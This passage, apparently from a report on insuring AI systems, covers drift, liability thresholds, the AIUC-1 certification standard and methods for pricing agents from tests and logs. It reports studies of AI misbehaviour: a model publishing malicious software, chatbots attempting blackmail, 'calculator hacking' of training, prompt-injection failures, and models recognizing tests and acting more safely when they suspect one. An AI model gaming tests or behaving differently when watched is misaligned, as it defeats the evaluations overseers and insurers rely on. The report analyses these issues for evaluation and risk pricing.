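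Statisticians call this covariate shift. The mix of inputs has changed, but the model is as good as before on each kind of case. An insurer that knows the new mix can correct for it. Singh and colleagues do so by giving more weight to the test cases that have become more common. In this example, each hard case would count as two cases and each easy case as three quarters of one, which gives the correct figure of 6.5 percent.

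Concept drift is harder to handle, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Fraudsters might invent a trick that makes their transactions look like honest ones. Reweighting old cases wouldn't reveal this change, and the method's proof assumes that the relationship stays the same. The insurer needs fresh outcomes, which may arrive slowly. A customer usually disputes a fraudulent card payment within weeks, but a borrower can take years to default.

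A recession would probably be the hardest test of the MKIII cover. Lucas describes a policy that excludes economic shocks, while Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior" among the risks its MKIII cover insures. Borrowers behave differently in a recession, so someone would have to decide how many of the extra defaults were due to model error. The two descriptions may refer to different contracts, because Armilla AI (2025), an insurance start-up, issued its own warranty on the same model.

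Munich Re's white paper sets stricter terms for applications that run on another company's generative model, since that company can change the model without notice. The vendor has to limit the test to a single task, restrict the inputs, define what counts as a false or harmful answer, and keep monitoring the results. If the underlying model gets worse, Munich Re can pause the cover, loosen the guarantee or raise the fee. This keeps the price close to the current risk, but the customer may lose some protection just as the model becomes less reliable.

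### How a classifier's settings determine its liability

An insurer could also require the customer to change how the model makes decisions. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021, since revised) works out what this would be worth for liability insurance. The paper studies classifiers that sort cases into two groups. A mammography model, for example, gives each scan a score and flags the patient for more tests if the score is above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

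Developers often choose the threshold that makes the most decisions correct. This works poorly in breast cancer screening. Only 0.8 percent of the women in the paper's case study have cancer, so a model that flagged nobody would be right 99.2 percent of the time. This approach also treats false alarms and missed cancers as equally bad, even though a false alarm costs $1,191 in follow-up care and a missed cancer can lead to a malpractice payment of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

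The paper instead picks the threshold that minimizes conditional value at risk, which here is the average loss across the worst 5 percent of scenarios. In screening, a missed cancer costs 10 times as much as a false alarm on average, but 82 times as much in those scenarios. The case study compares three ways of setting the threshold, both for general screening and for a clinic where 15 percent of patients have cancer.

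| Setting | What the threshold optimizes | Patients flagged | Cancers caught | Extra loss in the worst 5% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | 77% |
| Screening | Average loss | 0.8% | 16% | 51% |
| Screening | Worst losses | 15.9% | 67% | – |
| Clinic | Accuracy | 11.9% | 61% | 297% |
| Clinic | Average loss | 36.8% | 86% | 74% |
| Clinic | Worst losses | 71.0% | 98% | – |

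The worst losses enter the premium too:

premium = 1.15 × expected payments + 0.06 × (average payments in the worst 5% of scenarios − expected payments)

The first term covers claims, expenses and profit. The second covers a 6 percent return on the capital that the insurer holds for bad years. Without the second term, a policy with steady small claims would cost the same as one with rare enormous claims if their average payouts were equal. For the vendor that tested 2,000 cases, payments in the worst 5 percent of scenarios average about $4.6 million, so the formula gives a premium of roughly $640,000, almost twice the expected payment. With 20,000 cases, the premium is less than $1,000, though a real insurer would add a minimum charge for its work.

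An insurer can control a model's decision threshold more easily than a radiologist's caution, because the threshold is a single setting in software. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that the insurer require a signed record of the setting, logs of every score and the threshold in force, and audits. The insurer could then refuse any claim over a decision made at a different threshold, which would address one form of moral hazard.

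In the clinic, a company that had maximized accuracy would gain a great deal from the policy, mostly because the insurer would require it to change its threshold. But a screening company that had minimized its average loss would be worse off, because the extra false alarms would cost more than the reduction in risk was worth. The paper therefore suggests letting premiums vary with the threshold in such cases.

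These results come from 1,000 simulated cost scenarios, which the paper calibrates to malpractice statistics because there is no record of lawsuits over such models. They also show how much harm a liability premium leaves out. At the safest screening threshold, the model still misses about 131 cancers a year, and the paper assumes that 2 percent of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, so the insurer pays for two or three of them. The policy also caps payouts at $3 million a year, while liability in the worst scenarios averages about $13 million.

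### What the price of a guarantee can test

The price of a performance guarantee is probably the most direct test insurance now offers of a claim about an AI, because the claim is a number, both sides can observe the outcome, and the task is narrow enough for a representative test. Michael von Gablenz, who now heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, calls premiums a "soft regulation" signal of model quality, according to an interview summary on the page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*.

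Hardly anyone receives that signal, because the premiums are private. MKIII disclosed only that lenders on its platform had together paid millions of dollars for tens of millions of dollars of cover, and it didn't separate Munich Re's policy from Armilla's. Customers usually learn only that a guarantee exists. Munich Re says its checks ensure that only reliable products get cover, which would make the guarantee informative even without the price. But von Gablenz also told the Financial Times that the company was comfortable insuring error rates "from very low to high", with premiums that reflect the difference. If so, customers would need to see the premium to tell whether a model's expected error rate was low or high. Munich Re also doesn't appear to have published claims figures that would show whether its premiums have matched the errors that followed.

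The price is also a poor measure of wider safety risks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think insurers may be able to model self-driving car crashes fairly well, because crashes are visible and numerous enough to count. They expect much less success with generative and agentic AI, whose failures range from a chatbot that alerts nobody about a suicidal user to an agent that develops malware. Such incidents are varied and often hidden, and the most catastrophic ones may be too rare to provide useful data.

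Schwarcz and Wolff's argument applies to aiSure, though they don't discuss it. Munich Re can price a guarantee because the contract leaves out most of what is hard to measure, and the company describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses. A general-purpose agent that chooses its own steps is much harder to fit into such a contract. Suppose a business insured Claude Mythos 5 against misreading more than 5 percent of the business's invoices. The premium could reflect that risk accurately and still contain no information about whether the model would publish malicious software, as it did during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

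## The AIUC-1 standard and the first insured AI agents

A customer service agent that looks up accounts, answers questions and issues refunds has no single error rate for Munich Re to guarantee. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) instead bases insurance for such agents on certification. It writes a standard called AIUC-1, tests agents against it and arranges insurance for those that pass.

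Early Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, former METR chief operating officer Rajiv Dattani and entrepreneur Brandon Wang launched AIUC in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of the investors was Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dattani for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Underwriting Superintelligence*, has also invested in AIUC. In that interview, Dattani said that an insurer can't tell good risks from bad ones without an agreed list of precautions, and that the list is little use if companies check themselves against it. The insurance is meant to keep both the list and the checks strict.

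### What the standard requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), reproduces the version of the standard that AIUC released on 15 July 2026. That version has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
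| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authorized privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outside experts test for invented answers every three months |
| Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for invented answers that cost customers money |
| Society | 2 | Implement or document guardrails against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse |

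Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 130 detailed controls under these requirements, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Which controls apply depends on what the agent can do. For an agent that issues refunds, AIUC looks for evidence that it can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits and that a log records each tool use. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, and flagging high-risk outputs for human review is also optional, so an agent can be certified even if nobody approves its refunds.

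AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the January 2026 revision added a large set of controls for voice agents. Coding agents came next, and the two requirements in the July release that matter most for them are A008 and B010. Under A008, which covers passwords and access keys, a company should detect keys that users paste into a prompt, keep them out of the code that the agent writes, and store them securely. B010 calls for safeguards against known vulnerabilities in generated code. Lovable, which sells a coding agent, argues in *Setting the standard for agentic development* that coding agents should be treated separately because generated code can go straight into a live system, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before it does any damage.

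### From a gap assessment to a certificate

Certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC and the company first compare the agent's existing safeguards with the standard, and the company fills the gaps. AIUC then attacks the live agent. An outside auditor reviews the policies, code and other evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate after reading the auditor's work. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter. The company chooses its auditor from those AIUC has accredited. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba now offers the audits too.

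Testers base the attacks on a database of incidents, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. Some incidents come from research papers, including experiments in which chatbots tried to blackmail a user. Testers turn each incident into a set of scenarios and combine these with current methods of manipulating a model, such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text an agent reads. AIUC records how often the agent fails in each category. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that agents sometimes fail up to 25 percent of certain attacks in the first round, and that fixes often cut the failure rate by 90 percent.

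That improvement is probably smaller against new attacks. A company that has just seen which attacks worked can block those, so a retest with similar attacks makes its system look safer than it would be against a determined outsider. Labenz raised this problem with the founders, citing a study in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter, and that deciding when to stop testing is a judgment call about cost and confidence.

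Mindgard found no published rule on how long a company has to fix an agent that fails a quarterly retest, or on whether the certificate stays valid in the meantime. This matters to an insurer with a one-year policy on the agent, because the agent could fail a retest before the policy ends.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced the first insurance policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Its customers had used its platform to build and deploy more than three million voice agents for support, sales and scheduling. According to ElevenLabs, its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories.

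ElevenLabs published the number of tests but not the number of failures. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If AIUC had spread the tests evenly, each category would have had about 417, and an agent that fails one attack in 140 would still have roughly a 5 percent chance of passing all 417. The tests are deliberate attacks, while most callers only want to book an appointment, so an insurer also has to estimate how many callers will attack the agent and how much a successful attack would cost.

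The policy covers data leaks, unauthorized advice and invented answers that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. Companies buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most, so the premium does not reflect their other risks. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes the policy as covering the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

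Each customer writes its own instructions and connects its own tools and data, so tests of the platform can't represent all three million agents. AIUC likewise warned the Financial Stability Board that an AI supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular use of its system is properly set up. A customer can get its own certificate, which is quicker on a platform that already meets up to 75 percent of the requirements. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, gives the example of the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, which certified its enquiry agent in four weeks with less than two hours of engineering work.

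Established insurers carry the risk, but ElevenLabs and AIUC describe them only as "leading insurers". Mindgard names Beazley as one of AIUC's partners but doesn't link it to this policy. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, says AIUC markets limits of up to $50 million. ElevenLabs' own limit, deductible and premium are not public, and AIUC doesn't appear to have published a premium for any other customer.

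The premium might be a poor guide to the risk even if it were public. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects the data to price AI agents more precisely. This is normal in a new line of insurance, but it means an early premium may partly reflect how much the insurer and its underwriting agent are willing to spend to get that data.

### Whether a better test result lowers the premium

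More companies have since earned certificates. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced its certification on 6 May after an audit by Schellman, as Bramwell reported in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). By 27 August the coding company Cursor listed AIUC-1 among its certifications and offered the reports on request, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, added AIUC-1 to its public registry of certified suppliers in June. Certified companies decide separately whether to buy insurance, and AIUC doesn't appear to have disclosed how many have done so. As of early December 2026, there also seems to be no public record of a paid claim under these policies. The known policies are few and recent, so the lack of known payouts is weak evidence that the agents are safe.

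Kvist told Goldman that agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. Why You Should Join says that a company with fewer unresolved problems gets better limits and a smaller deductible. Neither gives the size of the discount. There may be no discount in the usual sense, because AIUC's partners offer this cover to companies that have earned the certificate. They would then have no uncertified customers to charge more, and outsiders would have no uncertified premium to compare with the certified one.

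The certificate records only a pass, and none of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. Kvist said much of the standard is about disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer can each decide what they will accept. The audit report gives the pass and fail rates for each risk category, and AIUC uses the test results when designing the insurance. The July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses how an insurer could turn such results into a price.

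Suppose two agents hold identical certificates, but in testing one leaks customer data in 0.5 percent of attempts to extract it and the other in 2.5 percent. An insurer that trusted the tests and expected the same number of attempts on each agent would predict five times as many leaks from the second and should charge more for it. The premium would contain information that the certificate leaves out. At present, a buyer can get some of that information by asking for the audit report, but the general public can't get any.

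### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers the incentives this creates the most important question about the standard. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

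Zeltser compares AIUC's certification to credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate them. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing the customer to a more generous rival, which contributed to inflated ratings. AI companies likewise pay AIUC for certification, and a strict certifier has fewer certificates to sell. The yearly price is five to six figures, depending largely on the size of the product.

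The parallel is closer for the auditors than for AIUC. AIUC has no direct rival yet, so a company that fails its tests can't get an equivalent certificate for the same agent elsewhere. But the company does choose its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Zeltser points to SOC 2, an older security audit for software suppliers, which has lost credibility because firms promise to make it fast and easy. AIUC controls the technical tests, which gives some protection against this. Competition could weaken that protection, and Mindgard expects other organizations to publish standards for agents.

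Companies can also influence what AIUC tests. According to Zeltser, the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the company chooses which product to submit and which tools and data to include. It could get a support agent certified and leave out the one that edits its production database. Some companies also help write the rules. ElevenLabs advised AIUC on the voice requirements and became the first voice company to earn a certificate. Lovable published its white paper on the coding requirements while waiting for its own audit. These companies presumably know more than anyone about how their products fail, so AIUC should consult them, but they have little reason to propose tests they expect to fail.

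AIUC acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside certification, that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety, and that reliance on a few certifiers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". The last problem is an accumulation risk for AIUC's partner insurers, because every agent AIUC certifies may share a weakness that its tests miss.

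### How much of a loss AIUC would bear

AIUC's founders respond to the comparison with credit ratings by saying that AIUC loses money when certified agents fail. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the rating agency Moody's had only its reputation at stake, while insurance gives AIUC a direct financial interest in keeping its standards high. He takes as his example Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products because they were paying for fire damage.

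AIUC works as a managing general agent and doesn't pay claims. Dattani said that AIUC's partner insurers would tie its pay to their profit on the policies, so it would earn much less or nothing after large losses.

In an example with invented figures, a company pays AIUC $100,000 for certification and pays a partner insurer $500,000 for a policy with a $50 million limit. The insurer gives AIUC $100,000 of the premium as commission. If the agent causes a loss that reaches the policy limit, the insurer and its reinsurers pay $50 million. AIUC loses its $100,000 commission but keeps the certification fee. If AIUC had 20 such customers and the loss wiped out its commission on all of them, it would lose $2 million, or 4 percent of what the insurers paid.

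The actual contracts are private, so AIUC's share could be larger or smaller. Kvist's better argument is that after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. This is a serious threat to a start-up that hopes to lead a new market, and it is similar to the one rating agencies faced, since they too depended on people trusting their judgment. Liability claims can also take years to arrive, while AIUC collects certification fees straight away. If a certified company buys no insurance, AIUC has no commission at stake.

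LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers shouldn't pick their own safety auditors, and that compulsory liability insurance would be better because insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. This argument supports trusting AIUC's partner insurers more than AIUC itself, since they have tens of millions of dollars at risk on a large policy and a strong incentive to check AIUC's tests before relying on them. How closely they check the tests isn't public.

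### The model underneath the agent

Nearly all the certified products are applications, and most of the companies behind them build on a model that someone else trained. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, which covers one certificate holder, describes the certificate as verifying a specific AI system or product. Kvist gave a commercial reason for starting with applications. A general chatbot such as Claude comes with no specific promise about how often it will be right, whereas a customer service company promises to resolve a certain share of its clients' requests and implies that it won't embarrass them, and those clients want to know who pays if it does.

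AIUC rightly argues that testing the model alone can't show whether an agent is safe to use, because much depends on its tools, permissions and instructions. Good controls can also make an agent safe enough to insure even if its model is unreliable. An agent that can refund at most $50, from a list of approved orders, can't do much damage whichever model it runs on. A low premium for that agent would be evidence about the deployer's limits, but would hardly test the developer's safety profile.

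The standard covers the underlying model in a few places, often through documentation. Companies must investigate their model supplier's data handling, security and compliance. For copyright, they can rely mainly on the supplier's protections if they document them. The two requirements in the society domain, on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, allow a company to "implement or document" guardrails, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the domain's controls. A company that only cited its supplier's published safeguards would be passing on the developer's claims without checking them. Kvist said the two requirements were among the most contested, because few businesses that buy a support agent worry that it could help someone attack a third party.

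The founders want to extend their approach to frontier developers. Kvist described starting with failures that cost millions of dollars and moving up to tens of billions as insurers gain confidence. AIUC has ties to one of those developers, Anthropic. Kvist used to work there, one of Anthropic's co-founders has invested in AIUC, and Anthropic's deputy head of information security has helped shape the standard. These ties matter little when AIUC certifies a property site's phone agent, but they would matter a lot if AIUC had to decide whether Anthropic's next model was safe enough to insure.

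## Pricing an AI agent from test results and records of its actions

An insurer that covers a certified agent still has to set a premium, with almost no past claims to work from. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 use other evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing an agent mainly from tests, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing it from logs of what it does at work.

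*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has many authors who would gain from a bigger market for AI insurance. Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for AIUC, which sells the kind of certification and quarterly testing that the paper recommends. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and Moody's, which sells risk models to insurers. The authors also include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as academics. Only Trout necessarily endorses every claim in the paper.

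### Why past claims are a poor guide

Insurers usually enter a new line of business with low limits, collect claims for a few years and expand as their estimates improve. Trout and colleagues think agents change too quickly for this. The length of the tasks that agents can finish without help is doubling about every four months, so it would grow eightfold over a one-year policy. New uses, safeguards and methods of attack appear about as fast, so last year's claims involve agents that differ from the ones being insured now.

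AIUC's analysis of public data suggests how large the error from pricing on old data could be. Between 2023 and 2025, recorded incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent in total. The worst losses grew over a similar period. In 2022 the best-known case was a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results that had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An insurer that priced 2025 policies on 2023 experience would have charged for about five times too many incidents per unit of use and far too little for the largest losses. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

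### From test results to a premium

The report's formula starts with an expected loss and adjusts it:

premium = (chance of failure per task × cost per failure × tasks per year × safeguards × sector × accumulation risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Insurers estimate the chance of failure from performance tests, which run the finished product on tasks like those it will do for customers and count its mistakes. They use the results like a table of past accident rates, except that the results come from simulated use of the current product.

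An insurer can often estimate the cost of an AI agent's failure from the cost of similar human mistakes, because a chatbot that copies a protected text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so. Adversarial tests, known as red teaming, show how bad the worst case could be. Testers look for the most sensitive data they can make the agent leak, or the most damaging instruction they can make it follow.

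Trout and colleagues would use data from the company that supplies the model to measure usage directly instead of inferring it from revenue or headcount, much as some car insurers record how far a customer drives. AIUC's partners report that usage typically jumps when a company moves an agent from a trial to live work, a jump that revenue figures wouldn't show.

The insurer then adjusts for safeguards. For example, some defences against prompt injection block it by design, while others use filters that a creative attacker can get around, and the insurer should give a larger discount for the stronger kind. Nuclear insurers have set a precedent for large differences by varying premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' reports. The last two adjustments are for the customer's sector and for accumulation risk. The following example uses invented figures to show the whole calculation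 for two companies that use the same model.

| | Online shop | Brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Costly failures per 100,000 tasks | 5 | 5 |
| Average cost of a failure | $400 | $20,000 |
| Tasks per year | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected loss | $8,000 | $100,000 |
| Safeguards | × 0.8 | × 0.8 |
| Sector | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| Accumulation risk | × 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Premium at a 20% profit margin | $10,000 | $187,500 |

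The report presents its formula as a sketch and gives no values for the multipliers, so underwriters would have to choose them by judgment. They could easily count the same thing twice, because a test of the finished product already reflects its safeguards, and the $20,000 cost of a failure already reflects that the customer is a brokerage.

Accumulation risk is the most uncertain part. Three developers supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use. Trout and colleagues think insurers can manage the risk for now by excluding losses that start in the underlying model, such as those caused by answers it invents. This would protect insurers, but it would also remove from the premium the losses that reveal most about the model. The premium would then mainly reflect how well the deployer had built its product.

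### How well tests predict behaviour in use

Gallagher Re's objection that insurers can't price from benchmarks applies only partly to this method. Trout and colleagues also consider benchmarks too blunt for pricing a particular deployment, and Gallagher Re recommends tests with realistic inputs, adversarial scenarios and continued monitoring (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Even realistic tests may not predict what happens in use, which is a harder problem.

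In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those measured after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. This supports using ordinary tasks to estimate how often failures happen and red teaming to estimate how bad they can be.

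The simulation's predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a way of gaming its training. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An insurer that set premiums in proportion to the prediction would have collected about five cents for every dollar of expected claims.

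The study also found that assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was, on average, at least as accurate as the simulation. But the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half. Past rates may therefore be a reasonable guide between similar models, but an insurer can't know in advance which rates will change. The study also measured how often models misbehaved, not how often insurers paid claims. Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that test results are no longer independent evidence when the insurer runs the tests itself.

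### Scoring what an agent did

Xu and colleagues, who are computer scientists in Hong Kong and mainland China, price what they call an episode: one customer, one task and the log of everything the agent did. Their software sorts each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting, and then scores it:

action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of (scope, uncertainty, timing, attribution)

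Scope is how much the action affects, and attribution is how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm. Irreversibility multiplies the other factors, so an action that changes nothing scores zero however uncertain the agent was. Reading a file has an irreversibility of 0, sending an email 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. Because attribution raises the score, an action gets a lower risk score if its harm would be hard to trace to the agent. That makes sense for an insurer, which pays only for claims that someone can prove, but it is a flaw in a measure of safety.

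The method combines the action scores into a session score, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions, and converts this into a chance of failure. The rest is ordinary insurance arithmetic:

expected claim = chance of failure × attribution × insured share × expected loss above the deductible, up to the limit

premium = 1.05 × expected claim + 0.3 × average claim in the worst 5% of outcomes + $50

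In the paper's worked example, a task called DataSync, a coding agent has to fix how a program reads dates and then run an update on a live database.

| Action | Irreversibility | Action score | Chance of failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six searches and file reads | 0 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Edit the date code | 0.15 | 0.081 | 5.9% |
| Run the tests | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Update the live database | 0.90 | 0.621 | 22.6% |
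| Check the database | 0 | 0 | 22.1% |

The ten action scores average 0.070 and the riskiest is 0.621. The session score is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290, and the paper's conversion formula turns this into a 22.1 percent chance of failure:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6 × 0.290)) ≈ 0.221

A failure would cost about $29,200. The example has a failure rate of about 22 percent and leaves out the deductible and the limit, so the expected claim is $6,453. The paper puts the average claim in the worst 5 percent of outcomes at $18,327, which gives a premium of $12,324. That average looks too low. At a 22 percent failure rate, the worst 5 percent of outcomes should all be failures costing $29,200 each, which would raise the premium to about $15,600. The premium also depends on the weight the paper chose for this average, which is 0.3. Elsewhere the paper tries a weight of 1, which would raise the $12,324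 premium to about $25,200 with no change in the agent.

No customer would pay $12,324 to insure one small repair, but the same calculation can also be used to decide when to stop the agent. In the paper's defaults, an engineer's review costs $80. A rule that pauses the agent when the chance of failure exceeds 15 percent and the action is hard to reverse would stop it at the database update. In practice, the insurer would set prices beforehand from completed logs and use the live log only to trigger such checks.

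The score depends on the kind of action the agent takes and hardly at all on whether the agent does it correctly. A reliable model and an error-prone one that took the same ten steps would receive almost the same score, even if only the error-prone one corrupted the database.

### What the experiments found

Insurers have no large body of claims over AI agents, so Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. Customers' average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 for companies that used agents only to look things up to $250,000 for financial operations. A single flat price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, compared with $569 for prices based on the customer, the task and the log. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode. When the simulation allowed them to leave, the price rose towards the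 cost of the riskiest customers, a problem that insurers fear and call adverse selection.

The simulation made accurate pricing easy because it generated the action scores by adding a little random noise to each episode's hidden chance of failure. As a result, the method's estimates ranked the episodes almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948. The drop to $569 measures what an insurer would gain if logs revealed risk this clearly.

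Real logs were much less informative. The paper used 5,000 of them from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts at software tasks, to test whether its risk model could identify failed attempts. The model reached an AUC of 0.637, meaning that, given one failed and one successful attempt, it rated the failed one as riskier about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A neural network trained on sequences of tool use did only slightly better, at 0.676.

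Even 0.637 may overstate how well the method works, because the paper lists the session score alone at 0.548. It describes the better model as the same score with two fitted constants, but those constants can't improve how the score ranks attempts, so the better result must depend on something else. In a small trial on customer service tasks, the relationship between the score and failure could even reverse, because an agent sometimes failed by doing too little.

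In another experiment, the paper assigned 1,000 SWE-smith logs to its customer types and compared rules for when a person should step in to prevent losses. One rule called for a review whenever the expected saving exceeded the review's cost. It required reviews in 18.8 percent of episodes and cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of episodes by 72 percent, from about $11,000 to $3,069. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database action and financial action required reviews in 25.7 percent of episodes and reduced that average only to $5,018. Better pricing without reviews didn't reduce these losses. But nobody actually stopped an agent in this experiment, and the paper's own rules determined both the size of each loss and how much of it a review would have prevented.

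The dollar figures throughout come from such rules, which Xu and colleagues based on public incidents, wage data and their own scenarios. They had an expert check 300 of the labels the rules produced for real logs, and the expert accepted 295 unchanged. The expert also judged whether the reasoning behind the loss held up, recording "yes" for 53.7 percent of the logs and "partial" for the rest. The audit makes the labels more credible as descriptions of what went wrong, but it couldn't test the dollar amounts because no insurer had paid a claim on any of these episodes. The paper therefore presents its results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

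### One model, many premiums

Both proposals treat risk as a property of the deployment, so a deployer's premium doesn't measure how safe the underlying model is. In the invented example above, the brokerage's premium is almost 19 times the online shop's, although both use the same model with the same failure rate. Xu and colleagues think an insurer can't sensibly price an unrestricted general-purpose agent at all, and would insure only agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of comparable tasks.

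To grade the model itself, an insurer would have to change only the model and keep the same tasks, customers, tools, permissions, safeguards and policy terms. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose safety records aren't comparable if the cars drove in different conditions or their makers collected the data differently.

The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions, also has to stay the same. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three scaffolds and found that each failed in its own way, whichever model it ran. One stopped and reported that it was stuck, while another tended to accept plausible but wrong solutions. A customer is much more likely to sue over a wrong solution than over a reported failure. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing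 the scaffold can reverse which of two models scores higher.

The model still matters a great deal. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), switching between 12 models in one scaffold changed the share of tasks solved by 16.8 percentage points, while switching scaffolds under one model changed it by 4.9 to 7.2. But to isolate the model's contribution, an insurer would need to test each model in several scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings from 22 benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the scores for model rankings by at most about 0.1, because the benchmarks covered too few scaffolds.

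A deployer could roughly compare the safety of two models by asking its insurer to quote the same product with each. A model upgrade might prompt this comparison, since Xu and colleagues want major upgrades to trigger a new assessment. If the brokerage's quote fell from $187,500 to $125,000 after an upgrade and nothing else had changed, the insurer would expect losses to be a third lower with the new model. But the charge for accumulation risk can also change. If the new model were more popular and its accumulation multiplier rose from 1.25 to 1.5, the quote would stay the same even if expected losses were a sixth lower. The insurer would have to disclose that charge before anyone could use the quotes to compare the models.

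### Models that recognize a test

Pricing an agent from test results assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each major developer's family the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, so it doesn't show that they act on it unprompted.

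In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research reports that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests for deception, and asks developers for access to models' internal workings. Few insurers of ordinary businesses could expect such access. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 but could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model so often seemed to recognize the tests.

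Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent when it didn't. If an insurer based its premiums on the lower rate and customers experienced the higher one, it would collect about $62,000 for every $100,000 of expected claims. But the suspicion may not have caused the difference, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

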